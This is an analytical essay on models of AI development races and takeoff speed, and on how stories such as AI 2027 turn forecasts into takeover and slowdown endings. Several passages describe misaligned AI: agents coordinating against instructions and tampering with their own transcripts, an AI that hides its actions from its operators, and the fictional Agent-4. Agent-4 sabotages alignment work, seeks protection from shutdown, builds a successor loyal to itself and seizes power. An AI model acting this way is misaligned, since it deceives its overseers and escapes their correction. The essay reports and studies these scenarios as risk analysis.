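In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium, which is perfectly safe, and a race, which is 85% safe. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other does, so W represents enmity. Suppose the countries are equal, racing against a country that pauses guarantees victory, and a catastrophe is worth zero. If the other country pauses, pausing gives 1 − W/2 and racing gives 0.85. Both can therefore pause out of self-interest if W is below 0.3, which means second place is worth more than 70% of first. If the other country races, racing is better for any positive W, so a mutual pause requires each country to believe that the other will pause.

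*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which leaders think that coming second would be infinitely bad. Standard investment theory recommends waiting when a mistake would be very costly and impossible to undo, but these leaders abandon precautions however large the possible disaster. On this view, even a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race, because the winner would still expect to take everything.

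Companies may race to build AGI even when they expect to lose by it. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number, building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it, yet the firms continue. For example, suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 2 for every firm, and is otherwise worth 1 to its builder. The builder's expected value is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. But if a rival builds it, a firm that stayed out expects −0.8, so it prefers to take part. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this could explain why company leaders call for regulation while investing billions. When there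 are few firms, giving each one more resources could help, since they would spend some of them on safety.

In a race with a single move, no firm can respond to a rival's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) allows such responses by modeling two firms that advance over time until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops adds no further risk. When the danger is high relative to the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

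In the precipice model, knowing that a rival is close is dangerous because a team can use this only to decide how much safety to cut. Seeing what a rival does is useful if a firm can respond to the rival's restraint by holding back too. But if the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are moderately unsure whether the other is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

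Their later model lets firms slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability advances at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. There is danger only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's rises. With a constant hazard λ in the dangerous region, the possible outcomes are

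| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below that amount, the extra profit is worth the danger to them. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own growth while the rival's continues. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits on the hazard are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather they both kept pace with safety, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own.

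Faster safety progress encourages restraint here, because a firm that stays within the safe limit can still grow quickly. This is the reverse of the offsetting effect. Secrecy about unreleased systems makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could help rivals notice sooner.

### If nobody knows what safety costs

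Teams in the precipice model know exactly how much risk and speed each cut in safety adds. Fudenberg and Koh treat the hazard as a known function of technology even in their newer models. Actual developers can't measure the added risk or the added speed well. If they misjudge the danger by different amounts, the team that underestimates it most is more likely to win, because it drops the most precautions. The average developer's judgement would then be a poor guide to how safe the winner is.

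The trade-off between speed and safety may also be weaker than these models assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes it as a premise that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. But precautions with a negative alignment tax, meaning those that make a product more useful, would raise a team's score, so racing teams would have a reason to take them. The trade-off arises with precautions that protect against a catastrophe but do nothing for customers in the meantime.

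### A race inside a takeoff

Most race models cannot produce a forecast like Davidson's. The precipice race has no time dimension, so a 60% chance of disaster could apply to two years or twenty, and nobody can convert it into a yearly hazard. Fudenberg and Koh include time, but their examples discount profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time, so the unit is very unlikely to be a year. The firms in their model also don't buy chips. Takeoff models include dates, compute and growth but no rivals. The scenario *AI 2027* includes both rivals and dates, but its race is a story rather than a formal model.

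Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts a race into a takeoff model of the same kind as *Agreements Have a Clock*. Takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and each lab chooses the share of it that goes to capability research. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

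where F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is safety knowledge. The function h is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower lab has more of it at every level of capability, but also spends longer at each level.

A catastrophe at one lab destroys the payoffs of all of them. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the total hazard by at least

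N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs and Gan's values, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a single rule set the same research share for every lab, the delay would be worthwhile at 0.25%, because the rule would take into account the danger to all the labs, and a shared delay leaves their odds of winning the prize unchanged.

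| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

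The figures for different numbers of labs are based on the assumption that an extra lab adds danger only through haste. If just one of three labs adopts the share from the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls only to 57%.

In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the risk of disaster from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed. Because they speed up in response, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the added speed cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. He applies the same reasoning to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so the labs in his model would keep racing.

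If all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the precipice model, by contrast, public information shows teams who is ahead but does not let them use each other's discoveries. Gan cautions that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals.

He takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an example by the AI Futures Project, then sets κ so that racing labs choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race and shows how far other arrangements would depart from it. No value of κ gives the 50% for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, although published medians for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the labs would then choose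 more than 50% even without a prize for speed. When that chance is 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a much smaller gain than in the 75% case.

Investment is the main thing still missing from the model. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over the 69 months of the common rule it grows almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of the final amount is more than a lab's entire compute at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips while AI improved so slowly. In GATE, weaker expected returns would reduce investment, so the slow path might take far longer. Gan also leaves out income from customers and has no equation for economic output.

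In Currie's draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), racing raises consumption, and the competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner becomes more careful as it grows richer. The outcome is still often worse than it could be.

A full combination would replace GATE's planner with several investors, each choosing chips, research and precautions while anticipating the others' choices for years ahead. The modeller would have to find plans that are best replies to one another, which is much harder than finding one decision-maker's best plan. Gan simplifies the problem by having each lab keep the same research share throughout takeoff, and Fudenberg and Koh choose profit formulas that keep the mathematics manageable. There might also be more than one set of such plans, as there is between the two limits in Fudenberg and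 Koh's model. The same inputs would then be consistent with both a fast, dangerous takeoff and a slow, safe one, and a forecaster would need some other reason to expect one over the other.

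## Takeoff duration as a stand-in for danger

In Gan's model of racing labs, longer takeoffs are safer, but he could calculate this only because his equations include a hazard. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model include no hazard, so readers who want to know how dangerous AI is have only dates and durations to judge by, and they may assume that a short takeoff is a dangerous one.

### Three ways to time a takeoff

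People compared takeoffs by length long before anyone simulated one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As AI Impacts summarises them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Length clearly matters at these extremes, because people could build new institutions in a century but couldn't pass a law in an afternoon.

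In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy. He also warned that a slow takeoff might take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to cope if they had not prepared.

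*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a takeoff can count as slow on this test and still be quick. Suppose people's output stays at 1 and AI's output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people. The total therefore rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. AI's output goes from about 1% of people's to 300% in five years, yet the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced an eighth as much as people. No four-year doubling would come before it, so the takeoff would count as fast.

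Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it can do 100%, which is roughly where Bostrom starts measuring. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson says he chose this period because he thinks people disagree more about it than about what follows. The result also depends on which tasks he counts. The simulations with a median takeoff of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy have a median of 4.3 years for tasks in hardware and software research, because AI is likely to take over research tasks earlier and the measured period therefore starts sooner.

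In Davidson's account, takeoff can also be fast without a sudden breakthrough. He gave a 15% chance that it would last less than a year even if AI improved continuously. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and might grow a hundredfold. At a hundredfold a year, it would cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in one year.

### How much calendar time safety research needs

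The argument that short takeoffs are more dangerous is that they leave people less calendar time to do alignment research, notice warning signs, and change laws and institutions, all of which are needed to avoid a catastrophe.

For alignment research, much depends on how far AI speeds up the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeoff starts today and the first AI able to take over is ten years of capability research away at the pace of human researchers. If AI multiplies that pace by k, the dangerous system arrives after 10/k years. Making it safe takes eight years of work at the human pace. Of those, w years are waiting that nothing can shorten, such as watching how a system behaves over a year of use, and AI multiplies the pace of the rest by s. Researchers finish in time if

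w + (8 − w)/s ≤ 10/k

The table gives the year in which they finish.

| How AI affects safety research | 10-year takeoff (k = 1) | 5-year takeoff (k = 2) | 2-year takeoff (k = 5) | 1-year takeoff (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds it up as much as capability research | 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, except for one year of waiting | 8 | 4.5 | 2.4 (late) | 1.7 (late) |
| Does not speed it up | 8 | 8 (late) | 8 (late) | 8 (late) |

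If no waiting is necessary, the condition reduces to s/k ≥ 0.8, which depends on the relative speed of the two kinds of research and not on the length of the takeoff. If one year of waiting is unavoidable, the length matters again, and researchers finish in time only if takeoff lasts at least three years and four months. If AI does not help with safety at all, they need eight years.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up safety work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects AI that helps build better AI to speed up capabilities more than technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand what is happening. That would make s smaller than k. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, allow that AI could speed up safety research too, and cite a case in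 which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also explain that such successes may be uneven, because AI learns fastest where it can try something and quickly find out whether it worked. Some safety problems can be tested this way, but no quick experiment can settle whether a system will stay honest once nobody can correct it.

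The waiting time also differs between dangers. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. A single takeoff duration therefore cannot represent both dangers, because two years might be enough time to protect software but far too little to prepare for engineered pandemics.

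### Warning signs and institutions

Christiano expected weaker AI systems to cause visible trouble before stronger ones could cause a catastrophe, and thought a longer takeoff would give people more time to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected this in a 2021 exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that could hide everything would strike. People might also misread the early signs and conclude that a system is well behaved when it has learned to avoid whatever its operators would notice.

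If Yudkowsky is right, a longer takeoff adds years but few warnings. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against the strongest version of his view. Chan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, instructed to work in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board, and that some tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents acted even though they could not hide what they were doing, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training. But the attack is evidence only about systems that are bad at hiding, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. The number of warnings depends both on how long takeoff lasts and on whether AI becomes dangerous before it becomes good at concealment.

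Economic growth may not give much warning either. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI system could disempower humanity. He compares $3 trillion a year to automating 6% of cognitive tasks. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling might never happen, and anyone relying on it as a warning would react too late.

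The claim about institutions seems the strongest of the three. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world would have to make decisions much faster than human institutions were built to, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and AI cannot easily shorten an election or a treaty negotiation.

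Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would use extra time well. His example is Covid-19, which came in fairly predictable waves. As he saw it, the American drug regulator still kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. This is only partly convincing, because Americans gave up a great deal of output to limit the danger, even if much of the response was badly aimed. But the example suggests that extra months help mainly when someone has already decided how to use them. Chan and colleagues accordingly want governments to write emergency plans before takeoff gets under way, and to learn to use AI safely in their own work so that they can respond faster.

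### Shorter takeoffs that arrive later

Preparation can start before takeoff does, so the time available also depends on when full automation arrives. In Davidson's model, with the difficulty of training AGI held fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. In a longer takeoff, AI becomes useful earlier and spends more time helping with research, so full automation arrives sooner.

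Suppose one takeoff lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040, and another lasts three, from 2040 to 2043. With the shorter one, people get five more years before takeoff but two fewer years during it. The longer takeoff is therefore safer only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two and a half years beforehand.

It could well be worth more than that. Researchers in the middle of a takeoff can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, with AI to help them. But competition may be fiercest in those years, and a developer in a hurry may not use what researchers find. The five extra years may also no longer be available. The re-run of Davidson's model with newer data moved full automation to about 2030, which leaves little time to postpone the start.

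The relation reverses if the difficulty of AGI varies. If AGI is easy to train, takeoff tends to be shorter and to come earlier, so people have less time both before and during it. Developers have a smaller gap to cross, and because the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, they can cross much of the gap just by raising that share. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis varies the difficulty between simulations, and its short takeoffs tend to come early. Readers therefore need to know why a simulated takeoff was short before they draw any conclusion about danger from it.

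Long takeoffs have dangers of their own. If people gradually lose influence as AI takes over their economic and political roles, a longer takeoff might give that process time to finish before anyone objects. It also gives more developers time to build powerful systems, and some of them will be careless. A fast takeoff gives fewer developers that time, and Ord points out that rapid self-improvement widens the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A three-month lead matters much more if AI improves a hundredfold in a year than if it improves by half.

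### How fast software alone could go

The newest speed estimates concern a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the algorithms and data behind AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without additional chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in a Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that one is possible, because past research has improved algorithms fast enough that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system takes months and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power, but they think developers could find ways around both problems.

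Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Geoffrey Hinton, estimate how fast AI progress would become once AI does all AI research. The speed depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, because ideas get harder to find, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

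Several things could prevent or slow such an explosion. The limited data available suggest that it is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can take three months or more, though developers can improve a finished model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

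How far software could improve is even less certain. The Monte Carlo analysis in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies on interviews about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. In the comments, its author agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the analysis's range, and that a wider range would make "really dramatic intelligence explosions" more probable.

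These estimates are a weaker guide to danger than the speeds might suggest. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would add to the risk: society would have less time to steer and adapt, people would lose oversight as they did less of the research, and whoever controlled the best AI could escape the usual checks on power. Only the first is directly about time. Oversight can also weaken in a slow takeoff if developers hand research over to AI faster than they learn to check it. Anthropic reports that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

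Ord also objects that many of these models measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, but each copy is no cleverer than before. He calls this a labour explosion. Measuring efficiency shows how much research AI could do, but not when AI will become good at deceiving people.

### Two takeoffs of the same length

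Ord focuses mainly on the generation time, the length of one cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed after four years would be only 32 times its starting value.

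Ord proves that an infinite rise in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Once the generation time stops shrinking, progress can accelerate further only if each generation improves on the last by more than before. Bigger jumps are dangerous in themselves because they take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

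Two takeoffs can therefore last equally long but differ greatly in danger. Suppose both take two years and cover Davidson's four orders of magnitude. In one, the developer releases a new system every three months, each with about three times the effective compute of the last. In the other, it releases a new system once a year, each with a hundred times as much as the last. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that precautions that worked on one system have a 4% chance of failing disastrously on a successor with ten times the effective compute, and that this chance is proportional to the square of the jump, measured in orders of magnitude.

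| Takeoff | Releases | Jump per release | Risk per release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | about 3-fold | 1% | 8% |
| 2 years | 2 | 100-fold | 16% | 29% |
| 4 years | 4 | 10-fold | 4% | 15% |

A growth model that tracks only the smooth rise of effective compute would give the same duration, two years, for both of the shorter takeoffs, even though one is nearly four times as dangerous as the other. The four-year takeoff is also more dangerous than the safer two-year one.

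The differences come from the assumption that one large jump is worse than several small ones that add up to it. If the risk rose in proportion to the orders of magnitude, all three totals would be about 15%. Frequent releases also help only if people can find a system's faults before the next one is released. If finding them takes six months, a developer with quarterly releases will have released two more systems by the time it understands the first.

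### What a model could report instead

Duration is a reasonable guide to danger when the takeoffs being compared differ in little else and some of the necessary safety work takes a fixed amount of time. The takeoffs should start at about the same date and have similar safety spending, numbers of developers and gaps between releases. A speed limit on capability growth, one of the restrictions Ord mentions, comes close to meeting these conditions because, if developers obeyed it, takeoff would last longer without starting earlier.

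The period measured should also include the moment when AI becomes able to disempower people. Davidson expects AI to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks before then, and probably more than 85%. On that view, much of the takeoff is over before the greatest danger begins, so its total length is a poor measure of how long the dangerous part lasts.

A modeller could report several quantities that bear on danger more directly.

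| Output | What the modeller would have to add | Why it bears on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Years from today until AI could disempower people | A milestone, for example at 85% of tasks | It counts preparation before takeoff as well as during it |
| Speed of safety research relative to capability research | A separate equation for safety research | It shows whether safety falls behind |
| Growth in effective compute per release | The time between releases | It shows how far each system is beyond the last one people studied |
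| Share of AI's research that people check | A limit on human checking time | Unchecked systems could sabotage their successors |
| Leader's advantage over its nearest rival | A second developer | A large advantage can remove checks on power |

The third would be the easiest to add to the Full Takeoff Model, which already tracks the largest training run. The others need data that mostly exist only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how they oversee it, how fast their algorithms improve, and which incidents their internal systems cause. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers, because nobody can estimate r well without that information.

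## Takeover and slowdown endings written by hand

Takeoff models do not calculate what happens to the people who live through a takeoff, which is usually what readers of a forecast want to know. Some writers have therefore written stories around the forecast curves. They often take the dates and growth rates from a model, but they decide the endings themselves.

Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote endings by hand for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in 2023, with help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. In all three of the main futures Alexander described, AI improves at roughly the speed Davidson forecast, and people hand most of the economy over to AI systems.

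In the happiest ending, AI systems mostly do what people want. Before AI is able to design weapons that could destroy the world, people ask it for a way to defuse that danger, and it finds one. People eventually stop understanding how the world stays safe, but they still approve of their government, and AI obeys it.

In another future, people only partly succeed at alignment but still survive. The AI systems have goals that resemble human flourishing but differ from it in extreme conditions. For example, a system with the goal of making people feel pleasure might drug them. AI ends up controlling most of the economy, but because the systems have many different goals, it is useful for them to keep markets, laws and some form of shared government. People remain as a poor minority with legal rights and little power. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

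The darkest future starts from the same partial failure. Alexander compares people with Native Americans facing European settlers, and asks what might stop AI from taking everything. Moral scruples might, but nobody knows whether misaligned AI would have any. Fear of a fight would protect people only while they could still do serious damage, and they would lose that ability as AI took over factories and perhaps armies. People might also be safe if each group of AI systems worried about being the next victim, but the systems might see people as too unlike themselves to worry.

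The happy future happens only if alignment succeeds. If alignment fails, people's survival depends on whether AI systems with different goals have reasons to keep human institutions. Davidson's equations include neither condition.

All three futures take one assumption from the model, that progress is continuous and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. This is why there could be several groups of AI systems, but the model does not determine how many. Kokotajlo imagined that all copies of one company's model would have the same goals, and only 3 to 10 companies might be able to train the largest models. Such copies could act almost as a single organism, with no need for laws that protect minorities. People might have more room to bargain if companies adjusted each copy separately, so that a traffic system and a missile-defence system had different goals. AI could do the same share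 of the world's work in both cases.

### Forecasts and guesses in one story

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. Research supplements cover compute, timelines, takeoff, security and AI goals. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, but says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he can't take credit for the forecast.

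In the story, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any person and quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. By September it has Agent-4, which multiplies that pace by about 50. Agent-4 is also misaligned, knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and secretly works against the company.

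The takeoff supplement estimates these speeds by working out how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would shorten that time. In the race ending, AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027, can do all AI research by August, and is much better than the best people at every cognitive task by December. The team thought the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

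The team derived the story only partly from the calculations in the supplements. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the team did much of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but they mainly explain the team's reasoning.

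The year in the title is close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024, but his median had moved later by the time of publication. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it shows something like the team's mode, or single most likely date, and that their medians for AGI were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025, the team announced forecast changes that pushed the median back by a year and a half. In December, it corrected a mistake in how it had generated the curve on the story's graph of AI completing ever longer coding tasks, and added an actual trajectory from its timelines model.

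For the AI goals supplement, Lifland says, the team asked what AI would want, concluded that it did not know, and listed hypotheses. It then put the one it considered most likely into the story. Agent-4 wants knowledge, influence, protection from being shut down and other things that are useful for almost any purpose, and it wants them for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The notes add that Agent-4 might well care about people to some extent, although in the story it barely does.

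| Part of the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Size of training runs, number of chips, number of AI copies | The compute forecast |
| A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Kokotajlo's early judgement, which the later timelines forecast supports as one of the likeliest years |
| Time between later milestones | The takeoff forecast |
| What Agent-4 wants | One hypothesis from the AI goals forecast |
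| Whether anyone catches Agent-4, how people respond, and whether their response works | The team's judgement, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people |

### The vote in October 2027

The story splits after OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Other tests also raise alarms, although they have produced false alarms before. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. With DeepCent only two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

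In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins the trust of the American government. The American and Chinese systems then agree to replace themselves with a joint AI, which people believe will keep the peace. Both original systems were misaligned, so the new one is too, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

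In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Dozens of outside researchers join OpenBrain and question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. It aligns them, and they become superintelligent under human control. The United States and China again make a deal, but this time the American AI is aligned.

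The team decides how the ten committee members vote, and no quantity in the forecasts determines the result. Both endings start from the same month, with the same AI systems, chips and Chinese rival. The forecasts help explain why the committee hesitates, since a two-month lead is easy to lose when AI is improving quickly. In a formal race model, the leader's caution would instead follow from the size of its lead and how much it fears losing.

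The forecasts also don't determine whether the slowdown works. Lifland says on AXRP that the people in that ending have only a few months to test their methods and cannot be very confident in them. The methods do work, so the ending depends on good luck as well as a good decision. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if alignment took much longer, but it could not find political developments that seemed realistic.

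The committee votes only because OpenBrain catches Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and Lifland consider it "very plausible" that the company would fail to catch it. Then there would be no memo or leak, and OpenBrain would probably carry on as it does in the race ending.

A simple formula shows how these guesses interact. Suppose that a misaligned AI always takes over unless its developers catch it, slow down, and then fix the problem. The chance of a takeover is

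m × (1 − c × s × f)

where m is the chance that the AI is misaligned, c the chance that developers catch it, s the chance that they then slow down, and f the chance that slowing down lets them fix it. With invented values of 70% for m and 50% for f, the results are:

| Chance of catching the AI | Takeover risk if the committee would never slow down | Takeover risk if it would always slow down |
|---|---|---|
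| 20% | 70% | 63% |
| 50% | 70% | 53% |
| 90% | 70% | 39% |

If developers rarely catch a misaligned AI, the committee's decision has little effect on the total risk, even though it determines how the story ends. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that developers slow down after noticing trouble, but the formula also includes the probability that they notice it in a system that hides it as well as Agent-4 does.

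The two endings would be very hard to tell apart in a growth model before 2030. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and about four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. Shutting down Agent-4 slows AI research at first, because Agent-4 had been speeding it up about 70-fold and its first safer replacement manages only 20-fold. But the government then moves most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain, and the company recovers. Both endings describe GDP growth in 2028 in the same words, with robots building factories in special economic zones and new medicines arriving every week.

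In the race ending, production continues after humans go extinct. Robots cover the Earth with data centres and laboratories and spread through the solar system. A model that measured total output but not who receives it would show continued growth despite the extinction.

### What the team says about the two endings

The team wrote the story one period at a time, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step, rather than planning a bad ending and a good one from the start. It scrapped the first draft and started again, and this process produced the race ending. The team then went back to the October vote and wrote the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as the harder of the two because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

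The team considers the race ending more likely, but the story gives no probability for either. *AI 2027* also notes that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The team thinks slowing down is better than racing, but does not endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. The slowdown ending is its best guess at how people might stay in control after so much has gone wrong.

An essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, rejects even that modest claim. The essay, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praises the scenario as a whole, but calls the race the only realistic path in it and says that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". In the formula above, this amounts to setting f close to zero, so that catching the AI and slowing down barely reduce the risk.

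### Later models and newer stories

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, has since replaced its timelines and takeoff forecasts with newer models, which assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The group's takeoff estimate of a year and a half, for example, is for development at full speed. The models don't include a committee vote to slow down. A modeller could delay the milestones by hand, but the equations would not calculate whether anyone chooses to slow development.

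AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), narrows OpenBrain's lead. In the original, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind. Several companies seemed close to the lead at the start of 2026, so the new scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. It also departs from the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. With rivals that close, a company that paused alone for two months would lose its lead to American competitors as well as to China.

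In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list rather than another prediction.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan calls for a deal between all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which is far more than a vote in one company. Larsen told Axios that development would then take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. The group argues that this would reduce several dangers, including loss of control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

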